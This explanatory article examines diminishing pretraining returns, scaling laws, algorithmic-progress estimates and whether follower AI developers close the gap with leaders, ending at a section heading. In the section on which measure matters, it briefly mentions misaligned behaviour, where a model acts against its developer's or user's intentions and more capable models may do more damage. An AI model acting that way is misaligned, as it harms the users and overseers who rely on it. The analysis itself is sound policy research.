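# How AI developers catch up when returns to pretraining diminish, and what a crowded frontier means for risk and policy

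## What does it mean for pretraining returns to flatten, and has it happened?

A large language model produces text, code and other material by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. Developers of these models include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China. The most capable models at a given time make up the frontier. Leaders are developers of frontier models, and followers are developers whose best models are behind the frontier, usually because they have less computing power. Whether followers can catch up matters for AI prices, export controls on chips, and safety. Much of the debate starts from a claim about how developers train their models.

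Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text and other data, much of it from the internet. Post-training is all the training after that, including reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards outputs that pass some test. Since late 2024 leading developers have put growing effort into reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. Running the finished model is called inference, and a model that reasons at length needs more of it for each answer. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run because their trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are published.

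Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. In the data behind *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the research institute Epoch AI estimates that pretraining DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model released in December 2024, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is 6 operations per active parameter for each token (a short piece of text), with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, is about six times as large.

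Developers judge pretraining by the loss, a model's average prediction error on text. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates loss to resources such as compute. Each time compute grows by the same factor, loss falls by roughly the same percentage.

### Three meanings of "flattening"

Some people who say that pretraining returns are flattening mean only that returns diminish along the scaling curve, where each tenfold increase in compute lowers a model's loss by less than the one before. In the scaling law that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. Returns diminished in the same way when pretraining budgets were growing fastest, so this cannot by itself explain a change in 2024. In an example from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University,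 raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the pass rate of AI-written programs from about 65% to 75%. A billion dollars would apparently bring it to only 80%, and a trillion to 90%. CSET added that record pass rates already exceeded those figures, because users had found more inventive ways to apply existing models.

A more serious claim is that larger training runs reduce loss by less than the scaling law predicted. Outsiders can rarely check this, because leading developers seldom publish the loss or compute of their largest runs. They can see whether a model is useful, but usefulness is not the same as loss. Sara Hooker's essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* argues that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss, not performance on tasks. A model can therefore reach its predicted loss and still disappoint its users.

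Scaling can also stop because an input runs out. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the institute GovAI, describes pretraining data as a largely shared and finite pool from the internet that Chinese and American developers both draw on. Google's Gemini team was less worried. Gemini had trained on only a portion of the available video data, according to notes by gdymind on the team's answers at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. Money may be the tighter limit. Well before the data runs out, the next tenfold increase in scale can cost a developer more than it is worth, or the same money can buy more if spent on something else.

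### The slowdown reports of 2024 and 2025

In November 2024 Reuters reported that scaling up AI models was bringing diminishing returns. Tunguz, an investor who writes about technology, later recalled that the industry spent 2025 convinced that pretraining had reached its limit. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model to date, in February 2025, and the unenthusiastic response seemed to confirm this view.

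Later scores are more favorable to GPT-4.5 and place it close to the trend from earlier models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index that combines nearly 40 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale. In the September 2026 version, GPT-4.5 scores 137.6, while the trend through the best models without reasoning training stood at 135.6 on GPT-4.5's release date. The model's 90% interval (134.9 to 139.4) includes the trend value, though Epoch AI included GPT-4.5 when it fitted the trend, which pulls the two numbers together.

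GPT-4.5 faced strong competition from other recent models. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released two months earlier, scored 142.7, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three days earlier, scored 141.8. None of this settles whether GPT-4.5 fell short of a scaling law. The trend is based on release dates, not compute, so it cannot show whether such a large model should have done even better.

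### Frontier progress sped up

The best available scores have risen faster since 2024. If a pretraining wall had held back the whole field, they should have risen more slowly. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, from Epoch AI, fits two connected straight lines to the highest ECI score to date, from December 2021 to December 2025. In the best fit, the score rises about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year after. The 90% intervals for these rates (6 to 11 and 13 to 18) do not overlap, but the date of the change is much less certain and could be anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024. Using newer data and a different method, Epoch AI found a rise of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training.

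Leaders achieved much of this with surprisingly little extra training compute, if Epoch AI's estimates are roughly right.

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 141.8 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 146.9 |
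| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |

GPT-5 scored 24 points above GPT-4 with about three times the compute. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, used perhaps eight times as much compute as GPT-5 but scored lower. These compute estimates are loose. Those for GPT-5 range from 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, but even the highest is below Grok 4's compute.

It is unclear how general the acceleration is. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of four measures: on the ECI, on an index of mathematics tests, and on the length of task that models can complete, as measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The pace did not change on the fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML. Epoch AI noted that the three faster measures draw heavily on mathematics and programming, where software can check answers and reinforcement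 learning works best. The essay *General capability* also points out that modelling assumptions fix the spacing of ECI scores, so a one-point gain near 150 need not represent the same improvement as a one-point gain near 130.

The timing of the acceleration only partly fits the obvious explanation, reasoning training. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dates the faster trend in METR's data to February or March 2024, months before o1-preview, which it describes as the first model to reason step by step natively. In Epoch AI's table, the best score among models without reasoning training rose by only 1.4 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, then by 10 points in under eleven months, ending with GPT-4.5. So a good part of the early acceleration came from these models, during the same months in which the press was reporting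 that pretraining had hit a wall.

The most recent evidence does not point to a slowdown either. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its AI agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. OpenAI was measuring its own tools, and the rate varied widely by type of work. Globaia reports that METR, in a November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, estimated that progress there had about doubled. METR cautioned that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

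### Growth in compute moved to post-training

OpenAI shows the change most clearly. According to *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its gains came from post-training alone. SemiAnalysis attributes this partly to pretraining problems that it says OpenAI has since fixed. It adds that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google made significant gains from larger pretraining over the same period. The apparent industry-wide limit on pretraining was therefore partly a problem specific to OpenAI.

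Spending changed more slowly. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* still described spending on reinforcement learning as generally small next to pretraining. The balance has since shifted toward post-training. Qian reports a SemiAnalysis estimate that pretraining's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute falls from 67% in early 2024 to a projected 7% in late 2026, while post-training's share rises from about 5% to 55%.

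Pretraining compute appears to be growing even as its share falls, because total compute is growing very quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* finds that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. At those rates, total compute multiplies by roughly 20 to 45 between early 2024 and late 2026. If pretraining's share falls from 67% to 7% over that period, pretraining compute still grows by a factor of two to five, while post-training compute grows by a factor of 200 to 500. This is rough arithmetic on an estimate that is partly a projection.

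Even so, it suggests a marked change of pace. According to Epoch AI's figures, training compute rose nearly seventyfold between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023, a period of about the same length. The comparison is inexact because it compares single training runs with a developer's whole pretraining budget. Much of that budget may go to experiments, since Epoch AI found in March 2026 that final training runs use only a minority of research and development compute. A developer could therefore cut pretraining's share a good deal without shrinking its largest run.

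A developer can move its money in this way while still believing that pretraining works, as long as it thinks the next dollar buys more elsewhere. In late 2024, reasoning training was new and its budgets were tiny. That advantage may not last, because post-training also has diminishing returns. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI progress, argues that it takes roughly 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more inference. He also argues that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by letting them make use of longer answers, which cost more. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the first claim rests on little data, and that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast.

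### Pretraining kept improving

People most often cite Google's Gemini 3, released in November 2025, as evidence against a wall. Oriol Vinyals, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, credited improvements in both pretraining and post-training. He said the step up from Gemini 2.5 was as large as any the team had seen, with "no walls in sight". But he was promoting his employer's product, and although Gemini 3 Pro's score of 153.1 on the index was a record, it was about a point below what the trend for reasoning models predicted for that date.

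Observers also disagree about how much scale contributed to Gemini 3's improvement. Kellogg (2025) inferred that Gemini 3 was much larger than its predecessor, citing its score on a type of accuracy measure that rises with model size among open-weight models. Tunguz wrote that both models had one trillion parameters. If Tunguz is right, Google improved its pretraining through better data, better methods or longer training, and Gemini 3 provides little evidence about the returns to a bigger model.

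OpenAI has since offered more direct evidence. In November 2026, according to thezvi's *AI #196*, it published figures on how the perplexity of its pretrained models had improved over time. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss, so lower is again better. OpenAI called on other developers to publish the same numbers and, according to thezvi's *AI #197*, suggested them as a measure that could help pace the frontier. Falling perplexity rules out the crudest version of the wall claim, that further pretraining achieves nothing. Testing whether the gains fall short of the scaling law would also require knowing the compute behind each model.

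On the evidence so far, pretraining returns are diminishing as they always have, and growth in pretraining compute has probably slowed. Nobody outside the developers has shown that results were worse than scaling laws predict.

### Diminishing returns, a slower frontier and catch-up

Inferring from diminishing pretraining returns that the frontier is slowing requires further premises, and so does inferring from a slowing frontier that followers are catching up. Commentators often make both inferences without them.

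Diminishing returns to pretraining slow progress at the frontier only if leading developers stop raising their budgets fast enough to compensate and no other source of progress makes up the difference. Under a scaling law, a developer that quadruples its compute every year gets the same percentage fall in loss every year, even though each added operation reduces loss by less. When growth in pretraining slowed, post-training and better methods more than made up for it.

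A slower frontier helps followers catch up only if they keep improving faster than the leaders, and they may not. If developers run out of the internet data they all share, a follower that slows to the leader's pace stays just as far behind. Followers may also gain on a frontier that is speeding up, for instance by training on the leaders' outputs or by adopting a new method while it is still cheap.

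## How do diminishing returns shrink the gap between a leader and a follower?

A leader can outspend a follower by a wider margin every year and still see its advantage shrink. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) illustrate this in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* with a calculation about two imaginary developers. Both first train a model on $1,000 of compute, which buys about 10²⁰ FLOP at the price the paper assumes. The leader then multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year, while the follower keeps spending $1,000 on each new model. The paper calls these low-budget models "meek".

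Both developers face the same scaling law, in which L is the loss and C is compute:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is the irreducible loss, which remains no matter how much compute a developer uses, because no model can predict text perfectly. The other term is the reducible loss, and each tenfold increase in compute cuts it by 30%.

Compute here means effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data. The follower's effective compute grows even if its budget stays fixed. Each year, better hardware gives 1.4 times as many operations per dollar, and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as productive. Together they multiply the follower's effective compute by 3.92 a year. The leader gets the same gains and also increases its spending, so its effective compute grows about 14-fold a year.

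### Why the gap widens and then narrows

At first the leader pulls away, because its reducible loss falls by 34% a year and the follower's by only 19%. But a percentage cut removes less and less as the reducible loss gets smaller. Let s be the growth that both developers share (3.92), i the growth in the leader's spending (3.57) and α the exponent (0.155). After t years the gap in loss is:

gap = 0.85 × [s^(−αt) − (s × i)^(−αt)]

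The 0.85 is the reducible loss that both developers start with. The gap stops widening when both are losing the same amount of loss per year. Setting the derivative of the gap to zero gives the date:

t = ln[ln(s × i) / ln s] / (α × ln i)

With the paper's values, ln(s × i) is 2.64 and ln s is 1.37, a ratio of 1.93. The logarithm of that ratio is 0.66, and dividing it by 0.197 gives about 3.3 years. By then the leader has about half as much reducible loss as the follower but cuts it nearly twice as fast in proportional terms, so both reduce their loss at the same absolute rate.

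The date of the peak does not depend on the starting budget, so the gap peaks about 3.3 years after any given budget was last enough to train the world's best model. The date depends strongly on the exponent. With 0.057, the value from OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, the formula puts the peak at about 9 years, while the paper gives about 10.

The table applies the formula to the $1,000 follower. The lag is how long the follower takes to reach a given loss after the leader has reached it.

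| Years from the start | Leader's spending relative to the follower's | Gap in loss | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 times | 0.12 | 0.5 years |
| 3.3 | 70 times | 0.20 | 1.6 years |
| 5 | 580 times | 0.18 | 2.4 years |
| 10 | 340,000 times | 0.09 | 4.8 years |

The leader's advantage in loss is largest at 3.3 years, and without its extra spending it would have no advantage. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a brief on the paper, goes further than the formula when it describes this turning point as the moment when additional spending stops delivering meaningful gains. In year ten the leader spends about $340 million on a model, yet the gap is less than half its peak.

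Real followers rarely freeze their budgets. If a follower always has a tenth of the leader's effective compute as both grow, the gap in reducible loss narrows from the start. With the follower at 10²⁴ FLOP and the leader at 10²⁵, their reducible losses are 0.204 and 0.143, a gap of 0.061. After both grow a hundredfold, to 10²⁶ and 10²⁷, the losses are 0.100 and 0.070, and the gap has halved to 0.030.

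To make these gaps easier to interpret, the paper also calculates how much ordinary text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts better. At a 5% error rate, the observer needs about 43 tokens for a gap of 0.061 and about 88 for a gap of 0.030.

The paper predicts that the gap will close much faster for people who only want to run models. It assumes that falling prices let a user on a fixed budget run a model nine times larger each year. Training a model ten times larger takes about a hundred times more compute, so that user can soon afford to run the best model available.

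The paper's data fit this second calculation better than the first. Among models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, the best quickly closed in on the overall leader on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The paper had no good data on training budgets, so it used parameter count as a rough substitute. By that measure, the gap looked constant or even growing.

### A smaller gap can come with a longer lag

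The table shows the follower falling further behind in time even as the gap in loss narrows. In year ten, its model matches the one the leader had 4.8 years earlier. The lag grows by almost half a year every year because the leader's effective compute always grows faster than the follower's.

The follower with a tenth of the leader's compute instead stays about ten and a half months behind, because that is how long its effective compute takes to grow tenfold at the paper's growth rates. Its gap in loss still shrinks by about a third each year. On a scale that rises with the logarithm of compute, the gap would not shrink, because a tenfold advantage is always worth the same number of points.

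When the lag is steady, the gap is roughly the speed of the frontier multiplied by the lag. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which developed the method behind the ECI, used this relationship in reverse to estimate the lag. On its scale, frontier models improved by 0.55 units a year, and the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other. Dividing 0.2 by 0.55 gives a little over four months, and the paper concluded that the leading developers were probably a few months apart.

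A change in the score gap is therefore easy to misread, because the gap can change while the follower's lag in time stays the same. When growth in the best ECI score sped up from about 8 to 15 points a year, the gap for a follower that stayed six months behind would have grown from about 4 points to 7.5. If the frontier returned to its earlier pace, the gap would fall back to about 4 points, but the follower would still reach each level six months after the leader.

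### How long a tenfold shortfall lasts

For some purposes, the gap matters less than how soon a follower can reach a level that the leader has already reached. Suppose the follower's compute stays at a tenth of what the leader used. The follower then has to wait until better algorithms and data make each operation ten times as productive. If these raise productivity by a factor of g each year, the wait is ln 10 / ln g years. That is 2.1 years if g is 3, 1.3 years if g is 6, and about 7 months if g is 60.

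A follower whose compute also grows will reach the leader's current level sooner. If its compute triples and algorithms improve threefold each year, the wait falls from 2.1 years to about one, though the leader will have advanced further by then.

Published estimates of g vary widely. The figure of about 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which studied more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. The paper fitted a scaling law in which a given model size and amount of data become more effective each year. It found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This rate is the source of the 2.8 in the meek-models calculation.

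Ho, Denain and colleagues derived their estimate of about 6 from benchmark scores. They first estimated how much extra compute improves a model, using families of Meta's Llama models that differ mainly in scale. They then attributed any further improvement to better algorithms and data.

The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. The analysis estimates how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given benchmark score fell between 2023 and 2025. Across a series of scores on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the median rate is 16× per year and a weighted average is about 60×. Taking other evidence into account, MIRI settles on 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

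Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimate a rate of 2.1 times a year in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, based on extrapolating experiments on small models to larger ones. Epoch AI's review of the evidence, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

| Estimate | Improvement per year | What it measures | Time to make up a tenfold shortfall |
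|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues | 2.1 times | Pretraining efficiency, 2012–2023 | 3.1 years |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | About 3 times | Pretraining loss, 2012–2023 | 2.1 years |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6 times | Benchmark scores, mostly pretraining | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | Best guess for all training | 1 year |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | Cheapest model at each benchmark score | 10 months |
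| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | Cheapest model at each benchmark score | 7 months |

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because they cover different things. The two lowest cover only pretraining and end in 2023, before reasoning training. Epoch AI estimates the gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics tests. Some of this gain only shifts compute from training to inference, so a follower may need much less compute to train a model of a given level but more to run it.

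MIRI also differs from most earlier work in measuring how cheaply developers can reproduce an existing capability. This is easier than reaching it for the first time because followers know that the goal is achievable and can train on data that earlier models generated. Ho, Denain and colleagues exclude models trained on other models' outputs from their main analysis where they can identify them. MIRI's broader definition is better for estimating a follower's delay.

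But its weighted average is much less reliable than its median. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, the full version of the analysis, includes one benchmark level at which the required compute apparently fell by a factor of 30,000 a year. The line for that level starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used an unusually large amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less, and the analysis acknowledges that algorithms did not improve that much in a week. Without that level, the weighted average falls from about 60 to 25.

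The choice of level causes problems in other fields too. According to *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), an earlier estimate for image recognition could change about tenfold depending on whether the target was easy or difficult. Older methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute, which makes newer methods look less important.

The lower estimates also have weaknesses. Epoch AI reports that recalculating the figure from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues with newer data widened its interval to between 1.5 and 64 times a year. The method also assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any time, which is false. One critic argued that correcting for this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. The estimate from Ho, Denain and colleagues relies on just 12 Llama models to measure the value of extra compute.

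Two Alibaba models show that the training compute needed to reach a given capability can fall quickly. Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher with roughly a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a reduction of about 40 times a year. But MIRI chose the pair for its analysis partly because both models were unusually efficient. The newer model also reasons before answering, and it cost more to run because its answers were much longer.

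A reasonable central guess is that a developer with a tenth of the compute needed to match a leading model would have to wait about a year to catch up to it, though Epoch AI's interval runs from 7 months to 3.3 years. Even a commenter who disputed MIRI's method expected the compute needed to match a leading DeepSeek model to fall about thirteenfold in a year.

### Better efficiency helps the leader too

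These estimates describe how soon a follower reaches a capability level the leader reached earlier. They do not show whether the follower is gaining on the current frontier, because the leader can use most of the same improvements. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach any given level. The performance effect is that every developer, including the leader, gets a better model for the same money.

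Image recognition shows how large the access effect can be. Training a system to classify 93% of images correctly on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. But a developer that spent $1,000 in 2021 could train a better system than it could have for the same amount in 2017. If nothing limits how good models can become, the largest spenders keep reaching new capabilities first, and others reach them later.

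A performance ceiling changes this because once the best systems recognise almost every handwritten digit, for example, further investment gains the leader very little and others can catch up. Pilz and colleagues note that steeply diminishing returns could have much the same effect without a ceiling. The meek-models paper describes this situation, with both developers approaching the same irreducible loss.

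The two papers predict different outcomes mainly because they differ on how soon diminishing returns will outweigh the leader's extra spending. Pilz and colleagues note that AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly among large developers, and they expected continued growth to extend the leaders' advantage in the near future. In the meek-models calculation, such growth widens the gap only for the first few years.

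### When the follower does not share the gains

The meek-models result depends heavily on both developers having the same algorithms. If the follower benefited only from better hardware, its effective compute would grow by a factor of 1.4 a year instead of 3.92. With the leader's growth unchanged, the gap would peak at about 0.55 after nearly six years, compared with 0.20 after 3.3 years in the original calculation. In year ten it would still be 0.49.

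Leaders have become more secretive. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expected new methods to spread mainly through leaks, employees changing jobs and independent discovery, so secrecy may only delay followers. A follower that gets every new method a year late would reach a given level one year later, after 3.1 years instead of 2.1.

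Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from data, which spreads differently from algorithms. Millidge (2025) argues this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, although he sees signs that algorithms have recently started to contribute more. Patel and Han (2026) compared improvements in model design since GPT-2 with improvements in public training data between 2019 and 2025 in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They call the conclusion that most progress came from data a naive reading of their results.

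Better public data helps everyone, and followers can download it as soon as it appears. They can't do the same with private data. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including the tasks they use for reinforcement learning. A follower without similar data might not catch up just by waiting for algorithms to improve.

Private data also weakens the assumption that both developers learn from the same distribution of text. Reinforcement learning and AI-generated data let a leader teach its model things that internet text does not contain. "Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth" describes it as uncertain whether its conclusions apply in these cases. That uncertainty matters more now that post-training uses a large and growing share of leaders' compute.

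### When better algorithms favour large developers

The calculation also assumes that a new algorithm is worth the same to a developer with little compute as to one with a lot. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found an exception when they compared transformers, the design behind most current language models, with LSTMs, an older design. Transformers were about 8 times as efficient as LSTMs at reaching an easy target for loss and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one, which required more compute.

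When the researchers extrapolated to 2023 compute levels, they found a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times since 2012. Two changes that help large developers more, the adoption of transformers and a better balance between model size and training data, accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. For a developer using 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be just 20 times.

Some measured progress may therefore come from leaders using more compute rather than from new algorithms. A series of ever larger modern transformers appears to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer is a constant factor of two. A follower that already uses transformers already has the gain from switching to them.

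This is a serious problem for the imaginary developer whose budget stays at $1,000 forever. It matters less for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, which already trains at a scale where these methods work well. The evidence is also limited, because the experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and Epoch AI calls extrapolating them to 10²³ heroic. Epoch AI adds that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, and that better data explains this more easily.

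A future method could still favour large developers in the same way. It might look unpromising in small experiments, so only a developer with enough compute to test it at scale would discover its value. The leader would then have it first, and followers would benefit only after they learned how it worked and could afford to use it at a similar scale.

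## On which measures does the gap close, and on which does it persist?

The meek-models calculation measured the leader's advantage in loss, which cannot fall below a fixed floor. Many other measures of AI performance have no such limit, and on some of them the same two developers move further apart every year. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) work out which measures converge and which do not in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. Their team includes the researchers who did the original calculation.

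### Meek and mighty measures

They treat a measure as a curve P(C), which gives a model's performance at each level of effective training compute C. The curve must be smooth and must never fall as compute rises. Both developers start with the same compute, C₀. The follower's compute then grows by a factor a each year and the leader's by a larger factor b, so after t years:

gap = P(bᵗ × C₀) − P(aᵗ × C₀)

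A measure is meek if this gap shrinks to zero in the long run whenever both developers' compute keeps growing exponentially, whatever the starting point and growth rates. Otherwise it is mighty, and the gap may grow without limit or settle at a constant value.

The gap closes on any measure with a ceiling. The leader's score runs out of room to rise while the follower's compute keeps growing, so the follower's score eventually comes as close to the ceiling as the leader's.

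A measure without a ceiling is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, where C is compute. The proof also requires that the measure's growth relative to log log C eventually only rises or only falls. The leader's log C rises by log b each year and the follower's by log a, so the difference between them keeps growing, but their ratio settles at log b / log a. Taking the logarithm again turns this ratio into a difference, so the gap in log log C settles at a constant. With the growth rates from the meek-models paper, the ratio settles at 1.93 and the gap at 0.66.

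A millionfold increase in compute, from 10²⁰ to 10²⁶ FLOP, raises log log C only from 3.83 to 4.09 (using natural logarithms). Almost any measure that keeps rising at a noticeable rate grows faster than that, so in practice whether the gap closes depends on whether the measure has a ceiling.

### Two ways to measure the same ability

Benchmark accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the gap closes on this measure. But engineers also measure reliability by counting nines, which has no upper limit. A 99% success rate is two nines, and 99.9% is three. Fogelson and colleagues use the model's loss to connect the two measures. If a model must get every token of an answer right, its error rate is roughly its reducible loss multiplied by the number of tokens, as long as errors are rare. The number of nines then rises in proportion to log C, where C is compute.

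The leader's and follower's accuracy scores converge, but the gap in their reliability grows when it is counted in nines, where each extra nine is a tenfold cut in the error rate. Halving the error rate takes about 90 times the compute, and by the same scaling law an extra nine takes roughly three million times. At the growth rates in the meek-models paper, the leader gains a nine about every five and a half years and the follower about every eleven.

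The ECI probably behaves more like the number of nines than like accuracy. Fogelson and colleagues note that the capability scale behind it rises roughly in line with log C. A leader whose compute grows faster than a follower's should therefore keep extending its ECI lead, even as their scores on each benchmark converge.

In games, the gap persists in playing strength but closes in the win rate against a fixed opponent. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a player with twice an opponent's strength has two-to-one odds of winning. The Elo ratings used in chess are a logarithm of this strength. In several board games, including Hex and Connect Four, researchers have found that Elo rises steadily with the logarithm of training compute, so strength rises as a power of compute. The win rate against a fixed opponent levels off as it nears 100%. A budget smartphone can now beat the world chess champion,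 so more compute is worth little to someone who only wants to beat people at chess.

But even playing strength may have a ceiling. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* notes that the best chess engines would draw with each other endlessly from the normal starting position. Tournaments therefore start them from unbalanced positions to find out which is better.

The length of task that a model can complete has no obvious ceiling. Suppose a task has many independent steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% extends that to 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relationship to show that task length can grow exponentially even as gains in accuracy per step shrink.

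Real tasks don't fit the simple formula exactly. The same paper found that accuracy per step changes over a long task, and models may also correct their mistakes. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord abandoned his earlier hypothesis that an AI agent is equally likely to fail at any point in a task. The risk of failure probably falls as the task goes on, so agents do better on very long tasks than the formula predicts.

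### The same two models on two measures

Fogelson and colleagues use METR's data to show how much the choice of measure matters. METR's time horizon is the time a human needs for tasks that a model completes successfully 50% of the time. In their example, the leader and follower start level in March 2023, when GPT-4 was released. The leader's horizon then doubles every seven months. The follower keeps its budget fixed, as in the meek-models calculation, and moves along the same path at about 55% of the leader's speed.

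The table applies their constants to a task that takes a human one hour.

| Years after GPT-4 | Leader's success on the task | Follower's success on the task | Leader's time horizon | Follower's time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 29% | 1.1 hours | 22 minutes |
| 4 | 89% | 56% | 11 hours | 1.3 hours |
| 8 | 99.8% | 92% | 1,300 hours | 18 hours |
| 12 | Almost 100% | 99% | 150,000 hours | 250 hours |

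By year 12 the two models perform almost equally well on the one-hour task, but the leader can complete tasks about 600 times as long. These figures are an illustration, not a forecast. They extend a trend far beyond the data, and METR's measured horizons have grown faster than this since 2024.

The follower's lag is the same on both measures: in year eight it is where the leader was 3.6 years earlier.

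Like the gap in loss, the gap in success rates widens before it closes. For the one-hour task, it peaks at about 34 percentage points after three and a half years. For a four-hour task, it peaks at about 47 points after nearly five years, around the start of 2028. The leader's advantage on a difficult benchmark could therefore keep growing for a long time, even though the scores will eventually converge.

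### Which measure matters

The right measure depends on what the user needs. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers who work with AI coding agents. One checks the code in batches, each a few hours' worth of work, and wants as few errors as possible in each. Once a cheap model gets nearly every batch right, a better model adds little. The other wants to hand over the longest possible project and keeps benefiting from a more capable model.

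The cost of failure matters too. If a mistake costs little, the difference between 99% and 99.9% success may not be worth paying for. If each mistake is very expensive, the better model's tenfold reduction in errors could be worth more than all its earlier improvements. Fogelson and colleagues apply similar reasoning to misaligned behavior, where a model acts against its developer's or user's intentions. The share of tests in which a model misbehaves cannot exceed 100%, but the expected harm can keep growing if more capable models do more damage each time they misbehave.

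The problem is milder for followers that increase their budgets. If a follower keeps a tenth of the leader's effective compute, the simple scaling law implies that the leader always makes about 30% fewer errors. As both improve, the difference in accuracy shrinks toward zero, but the difference in nines stays at about 0.15.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure has units that represent equal amounts of capability. If equal increases in time horizon represented equal gains in capability, the step from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all the progress before it. This is a good reason not to treat a narrowing gap in scores as a narrowing gap in capability. But buyers can often do without a general measure, because they only need to know how much better the leading model does a particular job.

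### When only rank counts

A small advantage can be worth a great deal when only the best model is rewarded. If a government awarded a contract to the highest-scoring model, for example, the leader would win every time even if its advantage shrank almost to nothing. Fogelson and colleagues exclude such contests from their classification because the reward depends on several models' scores at once.

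Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to keep dominating in areas where one side gains only by outperforming another. Diminishing returns help followers much less in these areas. In algorithmic trading, a slightly faster system can exploit a price difference before its rivals do. Lawyers need to defeat the other side's argument, and entertainment companies compete for limited attention.

The value of a small lead also depends on how precisely the judge can compare the models. A 10-point Elo lead gives the leader a 51% chance of winning a single comparison. If the judge instead awards the prize to whichever model wins most of 10,000 independent comparisons, the leader's chance rises to 99.8%.

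### When competition closes the gap

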